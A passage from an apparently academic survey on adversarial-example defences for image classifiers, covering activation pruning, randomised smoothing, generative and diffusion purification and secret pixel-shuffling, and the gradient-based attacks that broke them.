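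The other defence puts its randomness inside the network. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) started from game theory, treating attacker and defender as players in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. The best strategy in such games is generally random, which is a reason to consider randomness but does not show that any particular random strategy is good.

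Their strategy switches off random neurons in each layer of a trained network, mostly weak ones. In a layer of m neurons with activations h₁, …, h_m, the method works as follows:

1. Give neuron j the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|, its share of the layer's total activation.
2. Draw r neurons with these probabilities, allowing repeats. The standard setting is r = m.
3. Set every neuron that was never drawn to zero.
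4. Divide each survivor by its chance of surviving, qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

The division keeps each neuron's average output at hⱼ, so the network still works without retraining. In a large layer, a neuron of average strength is kept about 63% of the time. The classifier averages its output over many passes, each with its own random draws.

On CIFAR-10, pruning lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 89.8% to 83.3%. Under an iterative attack that could change each pixel by 4 steps on the 256-level scale, half the usual budget, the ordinary network was 31.0% accurate and the pruned one 76.7%. Dhillon and colleagues had already given their attacker a form of EOT, averaging gradients over 10 draws at each step. But adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduced the pruned network's accuracy further, to 50.8%. An attacker who ignored the defence therefore did better than one who took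 it into account, which is a clear symptom of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues attributed the difference to the noise and computation involved in attacking the pruned network iteratively.

Athalye and colleagues then reported that EOT with 10 draws per step cut accuracy to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. Even when an attack counted only if it succeeded 10 times out of 10, accuracy at 0.031 was below 10%.

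Those figures do not apply to the defence as Dhillon and colleagues designed it. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that Carlini's re-implementation left out the averaging over many passes. To get back to about 83% accuracy without averaging, he doubled the number of draws to r = 2m. An average neuron then survives about 86% of the time, so he had attacked a much weaker defence. Once they restored r = m and averaged over 100 passes, EOT no longer worked, producing the attacker's chosen label on fewer than half of the images at 0.031 even after more than 10,000 steps.

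They then looked for signs of masking and found one in the original paper, where examples made on the unpruned network produced the chosen label 70% of the time. So they used BPDA, keeping the pruning on the forward pass but computing gradients as if no neurons had been dropped. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% at 0.031. The conclusion that pruning gives no protection therefore stands, but it rests on BPDA, since the defence would have looked strong against EOT alone.

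Dhillon and Carlini say only that the randomness makes the attacker's optimisation difficult, but the pruning rule suggests a more specific reason. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with an average activation of 1, a weak neuron with activation 0.1 survives 9.5% of the time, and step 4 then scales it up to 1.05. If its activation doubles to 0.2, it survives 18.1% of the time and is scaled up to 1.10. Its average output doubles, almost entirely because it survives more often. Backpropagation through a given draw captures only the change from 1.05 to 1.10, and averaging more draws doesn't recover the rest. The assumption behind EOT fails here because the image affects the survival probabilities. Treating the pruning as the identity avoids the problem, since each neuron's average output is its original activation.

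This would also fit a result that puzzled Dhillon and colleagues. They tried several other kinds of randomness, including noise on the weights, noise on the activations, and dropout, which switches off every neuron with the same probability, regardless of its strength. None gave much robustness, and they left open why pruning was different. In dropout and the noise methods, the image does not affect the probabilities, so averaged gradients are accurate. However, this explanation depends on how the attack code handled the scaling in step 4, and nobody has tested it directly.

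### Why fresh randomness averages out

To be usable, a classifier defended this way must label ordinary images correctly under nearly every random draw. It therefore has to respond to an image in much the same way whatever the draw, so an attacker can tune a single perturbation to the features that the classifier uses under every draw.

Averaging the classifier's answers over several draws gives the attacker an even more definite target. *Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that a classifier that outputs the expected score over all random draws is a deterministic function, so the attacker only has to approximate that function well enough. The paper also warns attackers that an image that fools an average of 10 to 30 draws, the usual number in EOT attacks, may not fool the full average.

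Gao and colleagues proved a theorem about this conflict between usefulness and protection in a simple case. Each input is a single number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, centred on −1 and +1. The classifier must identify which curve it came from. The attacker may move each number by up to 1, and the defence adds random noise with mean and standard deviation both 1. The researchers compared four versions of the classifier, measuring each version's robustness only on the inputs it classified correctly before the attack. The last column below is the product of accuracy before the attack and this robustness, which gives robust accuracy over all inputs.

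| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Of those, still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Noise added, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Noise added, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

The noise raised the robustness figure from 59.4% to 70.4%, but the last column shows that, at this budget, it never increased the number of inputs classified correctly under attack. The figure rose only because the noise made the classifier fail on more inputs before the attack, and the calculation excludes those inputs. Adjusting the classifier to the noise recovers some accuracy but loses some of the gain in robustness, and voting over many draws restores the undefended classifier exactly. The theorem states that in this setting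 robustness always falls as the classifier becomes more consistent across draws.

Real networks behaved similarly in their experiments. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they tested up to six random transformations from BaRT, a defence that applies a random sequence of image changes. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its ordinary accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

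### Later studies of randomised defences

After the 2018 attacks, researchers proposed defences with more randomness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examined several newer designs and concluded that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for it. Randomised smoothing has such a reason. It labels an image by majority vote over many noisy copies, which supports a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label.

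Gao and colleagues used smoothing to test when EOT is needed. It added little against weak randomness. When a classifier rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way, PGD fooled it on every image, whether the attack took 50 steps with one draw each or 10 steps with five draws each. Averaging over draws helped more against heavy smoothing noise. Given 1,000 gradients, an attack aiming for a chosen label succeeded 40.3% of the time with ten draws per step and 34.8% with one.

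Their results on older defences include a 100% success rate against activation pruning without EOT. This result should be set aside because, according to their appendix, they used Athalye and colleagues' pruning setting, so they probably attacked the weakened version that the erratum had corrected.

Fresh randomness also lets an attacker benefit from submitting the same image repeatedly. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, considered an attacker who does this and needs only one mistake. If the classifier is right with probability p on each draw, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, the chance that it makes no mistakes in a hundred attempts is 37%. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repetition does not help the attacker. Lucas and colleagues called this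 difference the "Nag Factor". To measure it, they fixed the random seed of a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier so that it added the same noise to every image. The fixed version was more robust to repeated attempts at every setting they tried.

Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the seed did not make smoothing easier to break with ordinary gradient attacks once the classifier voted over about five noisy copies, although fixing the noise loses the mathematical guarantee. A defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks, was also about equally robust with fixed or fresh randomness.

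The results were less clear for DiffPure, which adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. Lucas and colleagues stressed that the fixed version kept most of the robustness, but a 21-point drop is large. Alternating between two patterns gave 83%, and cycling through three gave 88%, the same as fresh noise. An attacker can easily average over three known patterns, so some of the gap between fixed and fresh noise may come from an attack that handled changing noise badly.

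Gao and colleagues note that randomness does disrupt weaker attackers, who know little about the transformations and can send only a few queries. It also hampers the query attacks that testers use, so Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a randomised defence also test a version with a fixed seed.

In all of the fixed-seed experiments, the attacker knew the seed. None tested what would happen if the defender kept it secret. Keyed defences do something close to this, but they also train the classifier with the secret. With a secret seed, the attacker would face one unknown random draw instead of a series of new ones, and could still guess keys and average over the guesses.

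## Cleaning the input with a generative model: gradients lost in long computations

Two more of the 2018 conference defences, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, clean each image before classifying it, which researchers call purification. Both use a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like. Purification is meant to turn an adversarial example back into an ordinary image that the classifier labels correctly. The process takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and an attacker who wants the true gradient has to compute it back through every step.

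### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, started from a model called PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel value of an image from the values before it. Multiplying all the predictions together gives the probability of the whole image. PixelCNN typically gave adversarial images far lower probabilities than clean ones, although its training involved neither the attacks nor the classifier. Song and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples fool classifiers mainly because they lie where there was little training data. PixelDefend therefore moves an image back towards more probable ones:

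1. Take the first pixel value and list every value within a set distance of it.
2. Replace it with the value on the list that PixelCNN makes most probable, given the values already cleaned.
3. Go on to the next value, row by row, until the image is finished.

On CIFAR-10 this takes 3,072 steps, each of which depends on the earlier ones.

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. To clean an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the code that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖², using 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting points. The classifier then receives the closest G(z) in place of x. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of the paper's classifiers was 99.7% accurate without an attack and 98.8% accurate under white-box FGSM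 with a budget of 0.3.

Samangouei and colleagues attributed this resilience partly to the loop, because an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps. According to Athalye and colleagues, the PixelDefend paper dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline for much the same reason.

### How a long computation loses its gradient

Suppose that a purifier turns x₀ into x₁, then x₂, and so on up to x_N. By the chain rule, the derivative of the result with respect to the input is a product with one factor per step:

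dx_N/dx₀ = (dx_N/dx_{N−1}) × … × (dx₂/dx₁) × (dx₁/dx₀)

If there are 50 steps and each factor is 0.5, the product is 0.5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is called a vanishing gradient. If each factor is 1.5, the product is about 640 million, which is called an exploding gradient.

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient wouldn't stop it if the computer could calculate that gradient exactly. But the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use round to zero after about 150 halvings, and PixelDefend has 3,072 steps. Well before the gradient rounds to zero, rounding errors can exceed the smaller entries and flip their signs. An exploding gradient doesn't help the attack either, because pixel values run only from 0 to 1. A slope of 640 million can therefore hold for only a couple of billionths of that range, and any realistic attack step goes far beyond it.

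In Defense-GAN, the factor for one step of gradient descent on a single number is 1 − ηc, where η is the step size and c is the curvature of the reconstruction error. The factor is below 1 where the error curves upwards and above 1 where it curves downwards, and both can occur in one search. Because the image enters the calculation at every step, vanishing factors erase only the contribution of the early steps, so exploding factors are probably the bigger problem. Other defences that run an optimisation for every image have the same difficulty. One example is LINAC, a keyed design that fits a small network (an implicit neural representation) to each input.

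The Defense-GAN paper's results showed two of the four warning signs of masking. The classifier above kept 98.8% accuracy under white-box FGSM, but only 91.4% or 93.1% under FGSM examples made on substitute models with the same budget. The black-box attack was also stronger against the paper's other three classifiers. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that the Carlini–Wagner attack, with no limit on the size of the perturbation, fooled even the most vulnerable model only about 30% of the time.

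A longer loop did not help against attacks that avoided it. On another MNIST classifier, increasing the number of steps from 400 to 1,600 lowered accuracy under the black-box attack from 93.3% to 90.8%. Samangouei and colleagues attributed the drop to too many steps reproducing some of the adversarial noise.

### Two ways round the loop

The simpler way is the identity form of BPDA, which suits PixelDefend because PixelDefend can move each pixel value only a short distance. PixelDefend's claimed accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an ordinary classifier and a budget of 0.031, was 46%. Athalye and colleagues cut it to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

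The other way is reparameterisation, in which the attacker searches only among images that the purifier leaves unchanged. Let g be the purifier and f the classifier. The attacker needs a differentiable function h whose outputs are all unaffected by purification, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. Then

f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)),

and the loop has dropped out of the calculation. The attacker adjusts z instead of the pixels, and the gradient passes through h only once.

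Defense-GAN comes with an obvious choice of h, its own generator. If the purifier always finds the closest image that G can produce, it should return G(z) unchanged. Athalye and colleagues therefore minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z)),

where the first term keeps the image close to the original and the second rewards a wrong label. They found an adversarial example for every digit they tried. The average ℓ2 change, divided by the number of pixels, was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for a classifier with no defence. So the generator can produce images that the classifier gets wrong, very close to ones it gets right, and a perfect version of Defense-GAN would offer almost no protection.

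The real version is imperfect, and these examples did not fool it. Gradient descent stops near the best code without reaching it, which can be enough to undo a finely tuned example. For instance, a one-pixel image might count as "light" above 0.5, with a generator that can produce any brightness. The original is 0.6 and the attacker submits 0.49. A perfect purifier returns 0.49, which the classifier labels "dark". But if the search starts at 0.8 and covers only 90% of the distance to 0.49, it ends at 0.521, which the classifier correctly labels "light".

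Athalye and colleagues resorted to BPDA, which reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55% at a maximum normalised distance of 0.0051. Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven defences that they broke partially rather than completely, and Carlini presented it as an open problem in a talk.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) solved this problem in a 2019 revision by looking for adversarial examples that survive an imprecise search. In the one-pixel case, an attacker allowed a slightly larger perturbation could submit 0.44, which ends up below 0.5 from any starting point between 0 and 1. Jalal and colleagues searched over latent codes as before, but added random noise to G(z) and averaged the loss over 100 draws, a form of EOT. They found that the defence's imprecision had only made the attack harder to tune. With the same distance limit and defence settings as in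 the earlier attack, the new attack reduced accuracy from 55% to 3%. With the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended, accuracy fell to 5%.

### Purification with diffusion models

Newer purifiers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images a little at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, adds its noise by computing

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

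where α sets how much of the image remains. The noise is meant to drown the perturbation, and removing it again takes 100 steps on CIFAR-10. GDMP, a related defence, also steers each step so that the result stays similar to the input. In its original evaluation, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

Backpropagation through 100 runs of a large network needs more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues therefore approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the process. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) objected that the result depends on the quality of the numerical solver. Their attack computed gradients through a process with fewer, larger steps and reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.28%.

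Checkpointing avoids the approximation by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the step's intermediate values when the gradient passes back through it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used checkpointing to compute what should have been exact gradients, and reported that DiffPure was less robust than first claimed. But it measured 62.11% accuracy under attack, almost 14 points higher than Lee and Kim found with their approximation, even though an exact gradient should normally give an attack at least as strong as an approximate one.

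### What DiffBreak corrected

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the earlier attack code and found several faults:

- Rounding made the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the original ones. In a test on one image, the resulting error after 100 steps was as large as the gradient itself.
- Guided defences such as GDMP use the input again at every step, which gives it a second route to the output. Earlier attacks left that route out of the gradient.
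- The code for DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, computed images with small steps but gradients as if the steps had been larger.
- Most attacks averaged over only 10 to 20 random draws. The gradient kept getting steadier up to about 64.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, before and after the corrections. In the rows with several purifications, an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets every purified copy right.

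| Test | Defence | Earlier attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One purification | DiffPure | 62.11% | 48.05% |
| One purification | GDMP | 24.53% | 19.53% |
| 20 purifications of the final image | DiffPure | 56.25% | 30.86% |
| 20 purifications of the final image | GDMP | 40.97% | 10.55% |
| Ten purifications at every attack step | DiffPure | 36.91% | 17.19% |
| Ten purifications at every attack step | GDMP | 31.05% | 7.03% |

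Kang, Song and Li (2023) had already reached 46.88% in *DiffAttack*, lower than the 48.05% in the first row, and Lee and Kim's approximation had come within a quarter of a point of the 48.05%. *ADBM* (2024) re-tested DiffPure separately and reported between 42% and 49%, depending on how much noise the purifier added. However, Kassis and colleagues used only 10 attack steps and 256 images in this test, so differences of a point or two mean little.

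The last two rows overstate the effect of the corrections because the attack also changed, from PGD to AutoAttack. The scoring is also severe, because an attacker who gets ten new purifications at each of up to 100 steps will sometimes succeed by chance. A majority vote over ten purified copies removes most of this effect. With that vote, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under the corrected attack and GDMP kept 16.8%. Voting over 128 copies raised DiffPure's accuracy to 47.72%. Purification therefore gives some protection against small perturbations, but much less than Nie and colleagues claimed.

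The corrected results also suggest that vanishing gradients were not the main obstacle. *DiffAttack* had identified them as an obstacle and added loss terms at intermediate steps to counter them. Once Kassis and colleagues fixed the gradients, the plain attack did just as well against DiffPure without those terms. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) had argued instead that averaging gradients over random purifications misleads the attacker. With correct gradients, its more selective attack beat plain averaging by only three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and did worse on GDMP.

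The identity substitute, which was enough to break PixelDefend, works poorly here. Under the majority vote it left DiffPure at 72.27%, over 30 points higher than the corrected gradient did, so testing with BPDA alone would have made the defence look strong. DiffPure's noise and denoising probably change an image too much for the identity to approximate them well.

The largest correction was to MimicDiffusion, which builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it again, which standard software does not do by default. The original attack therefore had no meaningful gradient, and the reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the missing derivatives restored, accuracy was 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 copies, and 2.73% when a single wrong answer counted as a failure.

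Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such results. They prove that following the gradient through the purifier shifts the distribution of its outputs towards images that the classifier gets wrong. The model's weights stay fixed, but its outputs depend on its input, which the attacker controls. Supporters of purification had assumed instead that a diffusion model's output resembles natural images whatever the input. The proof explains how an attack can work, but does not give the size of the perturbation it needs.

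### Larger, smoother changes

Diffusion noise hides sharp changes to individual pixels better than smooth changes spread over many of them. Kassis and colleagues built an attack that makes smooth changes and limits them with a learned measure of visual similarity instead of ε. It left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even when the prediction was a vote over 128 copies. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because the attacker may change pixels by more than 8/255.

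*TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth attack reduces a version of DiffPure to 0.0%, but reports that its own diffusion-based purifier stays substantially more robust. That purifier also held up against adversarial examples made on DiffPure and transferred to it. The direct test averaged over 20 random draws, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128, so the attack may have been weaker than it could be. The result also doesn't undermine the corrections to the earlier gradients.

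Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers might use random dynamics hidden from attackers, provided that this does more than mask the gradient. Earlier keyed defences also hid part of the computation, but in much simpler ways.

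## Secret pixel shuffling: the first key-based design

An attacker can average over fresh randomness, so Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a fixed secret instead. Their defence shuffles the pixels of every image into the same secret order, during training and in use. As far as they knew, it was the first cryptographic formulation of a defence against adversarial examples. In their tests, attacks that fooled an undefended digit classifier on almost every image caused errors on only 9% to 18% of images after shuffling. A control experiment that the same group published two years later suggests that the key contributed little to this reduction.

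### The design and the attacker

A secret key k selects an ordering of the pixel positions. A block P puts the image x into that order, and an ordinary network E gives the shuffled image a score for each class j. The prediction is the class with the highest score:

predicted class = argmaxⱼ E(P(x, k))ⱼ

The defender does three things:

1. Draw one random ordering and keep it secret.
2. Shuffle every training image into that order and train the network on the results.
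3. Shuffle every incoming image into the same order before classifying it.

A shuffled photograph looks like noise to a person, but the network can still learn from it because the shuffle moves pixels in the same way for every image.

Taran and colleagues wanted P to be independent of the training data, so that an attacker who has the data could not work P out from it. They also wanted the key to have at least as much entropy (unpredictability, measured in bits) as the image. A 28 by 28 digit has 784 pixels, which can be ordered in 784! ways, or about 10¹⁹³⁰. That is equivalent to a key of about 6,400 bits, more than the maximum of 6,272 bits for 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels. This entropy condition resembles the one for perfect secrecy in cryptography, but perfect secrecy needs a new key for every message, and this classifier uses the same key for every image.

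The attacker knows the algorithm, the network's architecture, and the training and test data, and can submit images and see the predicted labels, but doesn't have the key and cannot look inside the running system. Taran and colleagues thought this scenario realistic for classifiers on protected servers or special chips, and noted that biometrics and digital watermarking face similar concerns. Every classifier would have its own key, so a maker of self-driving cars, for instance, would have to train a separate network for each car.

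### The information-advantage argument

Taran and colleagues' case for the key can be set out in six steps:

1. Without a secret, the attacker has the same data and the same method as the defender, and can learn nearly the same decision boundaries.
2. A key that neither the data nor the method reveals gives the defender an "information advantage".
3. The defender loses nothing by keeping the same key for training and testing, because the network adapts to the exact shuffle it will meet.
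4. An attacker who cannot run P cannot carry the gradient from the network's input back to the right pixels.
5. An attacker who cannot see the output of P cannot train a "bypass", a differentiable stand-in for P, or apply BPDA.
6. There are too many keys to try them all.

A key differs most from fresh randomness in the third step. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues, in *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification*, point out that a classifier facing new random draws can learn to do well only on average over them. With a shared secret, the defender can train the classifier for the one draw that will be used.

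The fifth step depends on the attacker never seeing a shuffled image. Taran and colleagues wrote that an attacker with access to the output of P could "easily discover the key", or make the whole system differentiable with a trained substitute or BPDA. They therefore assumed that standard measures would restrict access to the system's internal results and parameters.

Li and Lo (2009), in *Optimal quantitative cryptanalysis of permutation-only multimedia ciphers against plaintext attacks*, showed that if a cipher only rearranges the pixels of an M × N image, an attacker needs only about log_L(MN) images to recover the key, where L is the number of brightness levels. For a 784-pixel digit with 256 levels, log₂₅₆(784) is 1.2, so two chosen images are enough. The attacker numbers the pixels from 0 to 783 and divides each number by 256. The remainder sets the pixel's brightness in the first image,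 and the whole-number quotient sets it in the second. No two pixels have the same pair of values, so the attacker can tell from the two shuffled images where every pixel went. This gives the key directly, without a search through the 10¹⁹³⁰ possible keys.

Hiding the shuffled images prevents an attacker from training a stand-in for P, but the attacker can still train one for the whole classifier, like the substitute Papernot and colleagues trained from queries, without separating the shuffle from the network. Taran and colleagues allow their attacker to send queries, but they left attacks that don't use gradients to future work.

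### What the key-holder can compute

Taran and colleagues preferred a transformation with no derivative but did not insist on one, and the one they tested has a perfectly good derivative. Shuffling is multiplication by a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. If z = Px is the shuffled image, the chain rule gives

∇ₓL(Px) = Pᵀ ∇_zL(z).

The transpose Pᵀ is also the inverse of P, so it puts the entries of the gradient back in their original order. Anyone with the key and the weights can therefore compute the exact gradient without BPDA. Shuffling a perturbation δ only reorders its entries, so Pδ and δ have the same ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 size, and the perturbation budget is unchanged. The shuffling does not shatter the gradient in Athalye and colleagues' sense, so all of the protection has to come from the attacker not knowing P.

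A four-pixel classifier shows how much the key can be worth. Suppose that the key puts the pixels (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) in the order (x₃, x₁, x₄, x₂), and that the trained classifier multiplies the shuffled pixels by 3, −1, 2 and −2. Its score is then

3x₃ − x₁ + 2x₄ − 2x₂.

The attacker wants to lower the score and may change each pixel by ε = 0.1. An attacker with the key brightens x₁ and x₂ and darkens x₃ and x₄, which lowers the score by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 0.8.

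Now suppose the attacker knows the four weights but not the key. Taran and colleagues seem to have allowed the attacker less knowledge than this. The attacker guesses one of the 24 possible orderings and, based on that guess, brightens two pixels and darkens the other two. The six ways of doing this are equally likely, and they lower the score by 0.8, 0.2, 0, 0, −0.2 and −0.8 (a negative number means the score rises), for an average of zero.

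The attacker could also use EOT and average the gradient over all 24 keys. Each pixel is equally likely to have any of the four weights, so its average slope is (3 − 1 + 2 − 2)/4 = 0.5. The attacker therefore darkens all four pixels, and the score falls by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 whatever the key is. With more pixels, averaging is even less effective compared with knowing the key. If a classifier has 784 weights that scatter randomly around zero, the average attack typically has about 1/28 of the key-holder's effect, because the ratio is roughly one over the square root of the number of pixels.

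A fixed key stops the attack that defeated random resizing. That attack exploited what the random draws had in common, but different keys need not have anything in common, because the classifier has to work under only one of them. *PPD* (Jafarnia-Jahromi, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2018), which presents a related defence, reports that its classifier did no better than random guessing with a wrong key. Gradients taken under wrong keys therefore have little to do with the image's true class.

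An attacker with the leaked weights can do better than averaging by using labelled images to look for an ordering under which the known classifier labels them correctly. Trying all 24 orderings of four pixels is easy, but 784 pixels have far too many orderings to try. The attacker then needs a more efficient search, as in PBA, a later attack on shuffling within small blocks.

### How the key can cancel

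For the simplest kind of classifier, an attacker can get a useful gradient without working out the shuffle, which contradicts the assumption so far. The following derivation is original, not a published result.

Take a linear classifier with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An undefended one learns the weights w that minimise

J(w) = Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ w·xᵢ) + λ‖w‖²,

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the training images and labels, ℓ is a convex loss, and the last term is an ℓ2 penalty on large weights. With λ above zero, there is exactly one best choice, w\*. The keyed classifier sees Pxᵢ in place of xᵢ and learns weights v that minimise

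J_P(v) = Σᵢ ℓ(yᵢ v·Pxᵢ) + λ‖v‖².

1. Multiplying shuffled pixels by v gives the same total as multiplying the original pixels by v put back in order, so v·Px = (Pᵀv)·x.
2. Reordering does not change a vector's length, so ‖v‖ = ‖Pᵀv‖.
3. Therefore J_P(v) = J(Pᵀv), which is smallest when Pᵀv = w\*. The keyed classifier learns v\* = Pw\*, the undefended weights in shuffled order.
4. Its score for an image x is v\*·Px = (Pw\*)·(Px) = w\*·x.

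The key cancels out, so the keyed classifier gives every image exactly the same score as an undefended one, and its gradient with respect to the original pixels is w\*. An attacker can get w\* by training an ordinary classifier on the same data, without the key, any queries or access to the defender's weights.

In the four-pixel example, the attacker's own classifier would learn the weights (−1, −2, 3, 2) for x₁ to x₄. Following them lowers the defended score by the full 0.8, whereas stealing the defender's weights and averaging over keys lowered it by only 0.2. The number of possible keys does not matter, because the attacker never guesses one. An attacker who cannot compute the gradient through P can therefore still have a useful gradient. Taran and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the training data, which in this case are enough to find one.

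Something similar holds for deeper networks if they are fully connected, with a separate weight from every pixel to every unit of the first layer. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, proved that the order of the inputs makes no difference to standard training methods in such networks, whatever their depth or width. The initial weights must come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the order of the pixels, as they usually do. The paper illustrates the result with linear regression. If two people fit the same data by gradient descent in different coordinates, they reach the same solution, each in their own coordinates. The same argument applies to every unit in a network's first layer.

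Li and colleagues were studying how many training examples networks need rather than attacks, but their result applies directly to a keyed defence. Giving a fully connected network a secret shuffle amounts to training it from a different random start. Some adversarial examples made on an unkeyed network will fail to transfer to the defender's network, but no more than would fail against a second unkeyed network.

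*Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (Ivan, 2019) reports that a fully connected network reached 59.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 whether or not the pixels were shuffled in a fixed order. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues reported that adversarial images made on an ordinary network substantially lowered the accuracy of a network trained on shuffled images, though they gave no figures. They explained that important pixels remain important after shuffling moves them. For example, if an attacker turns the white strokes of a digit grey, those pixels are still grey after shuffling.

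Their remedy, Permutation Phase Defense, applies a Fourier transform after the shuffle and keeps only the phase. The phase depends on which pixels are neighbours after shuffling, so a network without the key cannot simply learn the same function with the pixels in another order. Attacks made under one key did little more harm than random noise to a group of classifiers with other keys, except at large perturbation budgets. But a single classifier reached only 45% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues also found no effective way to test the defence against an attacker who has the weights, and they called its security in that case an "untested claim".

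### Why convolutional networks are different

Taran and colleagues used convolutional networks, for which the key does not cancel. A convolutional layer slides a small window over the image and applies the same few weights at every position. This suits photographs, where an edge or a patch of texture looks much the same wherever it occurs. The keyed classifier in the derivation above could learn Pw\*, the old weights in a new order. A convolutional network generally can't do the equivalent, because shuffling scatters the pixels that used to share a window over the whole image, and no single set of repeated weights can regroup them. It has to learn a different function, whose gradients can differ from those of the attacker's unkeyed network.

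The network also loses most of what made convolution useful. Ivan trained both kinds of network on original images and on images with one fixed shuffle, and tested the second group on images shuffled in the same way. No attack was involved:

| Test set | Convolutional, original order | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original order | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
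| Fashion-MNIST | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale images of clothing. On all three datasets, the shuffled convolutional network did slightly worse than a fully connected network, which shuffling does not protect. Spreading the convolution windows over a wider area raised the shuffled network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 62%, far below the original 88.9%.

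Taran and colleagues had the same problem when they repeated the 2018 design on CIFAR-10. The error on unaltered images rose from 21% to 47.03% because, they explained, the shuffle "destroys local correlations". This was one reason they moved to designs with several keyed channels.

Ivan found that the shuffled network made much the same mistakes as the network trained on original images, so it doesn't learn an entirely new way of telling the classes apart. Both did best on ships and cars, and both most often confused cats with dogs. These similarities aren't evidence about adversarial examples, but they make it harder to assume that the two networks share nothing an attacker could use.

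### The 2018 tests

Taran and colleagues tested the design on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using FGSM and the ℓ2, ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The table gives the percentage of images that each classifier got wrong:

| Test set | Attack | Undefended, before attack | Undefended, under attack | Shuffled, before attack | Shuffled, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
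| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 8.64 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 3.0 | 14.53 |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ | 1.0 | 99.99 | 3.0 | 12.24 |
| MNIST | FGSM | 1.0 | 92.1 | 1.4 | 18.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner ℓ2 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 12.12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner ℓ0 | 7.5 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 13.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞ | 7.5 | 99.9 | 11.5 | 12.55 |
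| Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 8.6 | 60.6 | 11.2 | 27.5 |

They concluded that even a simple random permutation was a promising defence. The figures are less impressive than they look, because the adversarial examples were built on the undefended classifier and then tried on the shuffled one. Taran, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning through cryptographic glasses*, describe this procedure explicitly for their later tests. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier, makes images that fool it, and submits them to the defended system.

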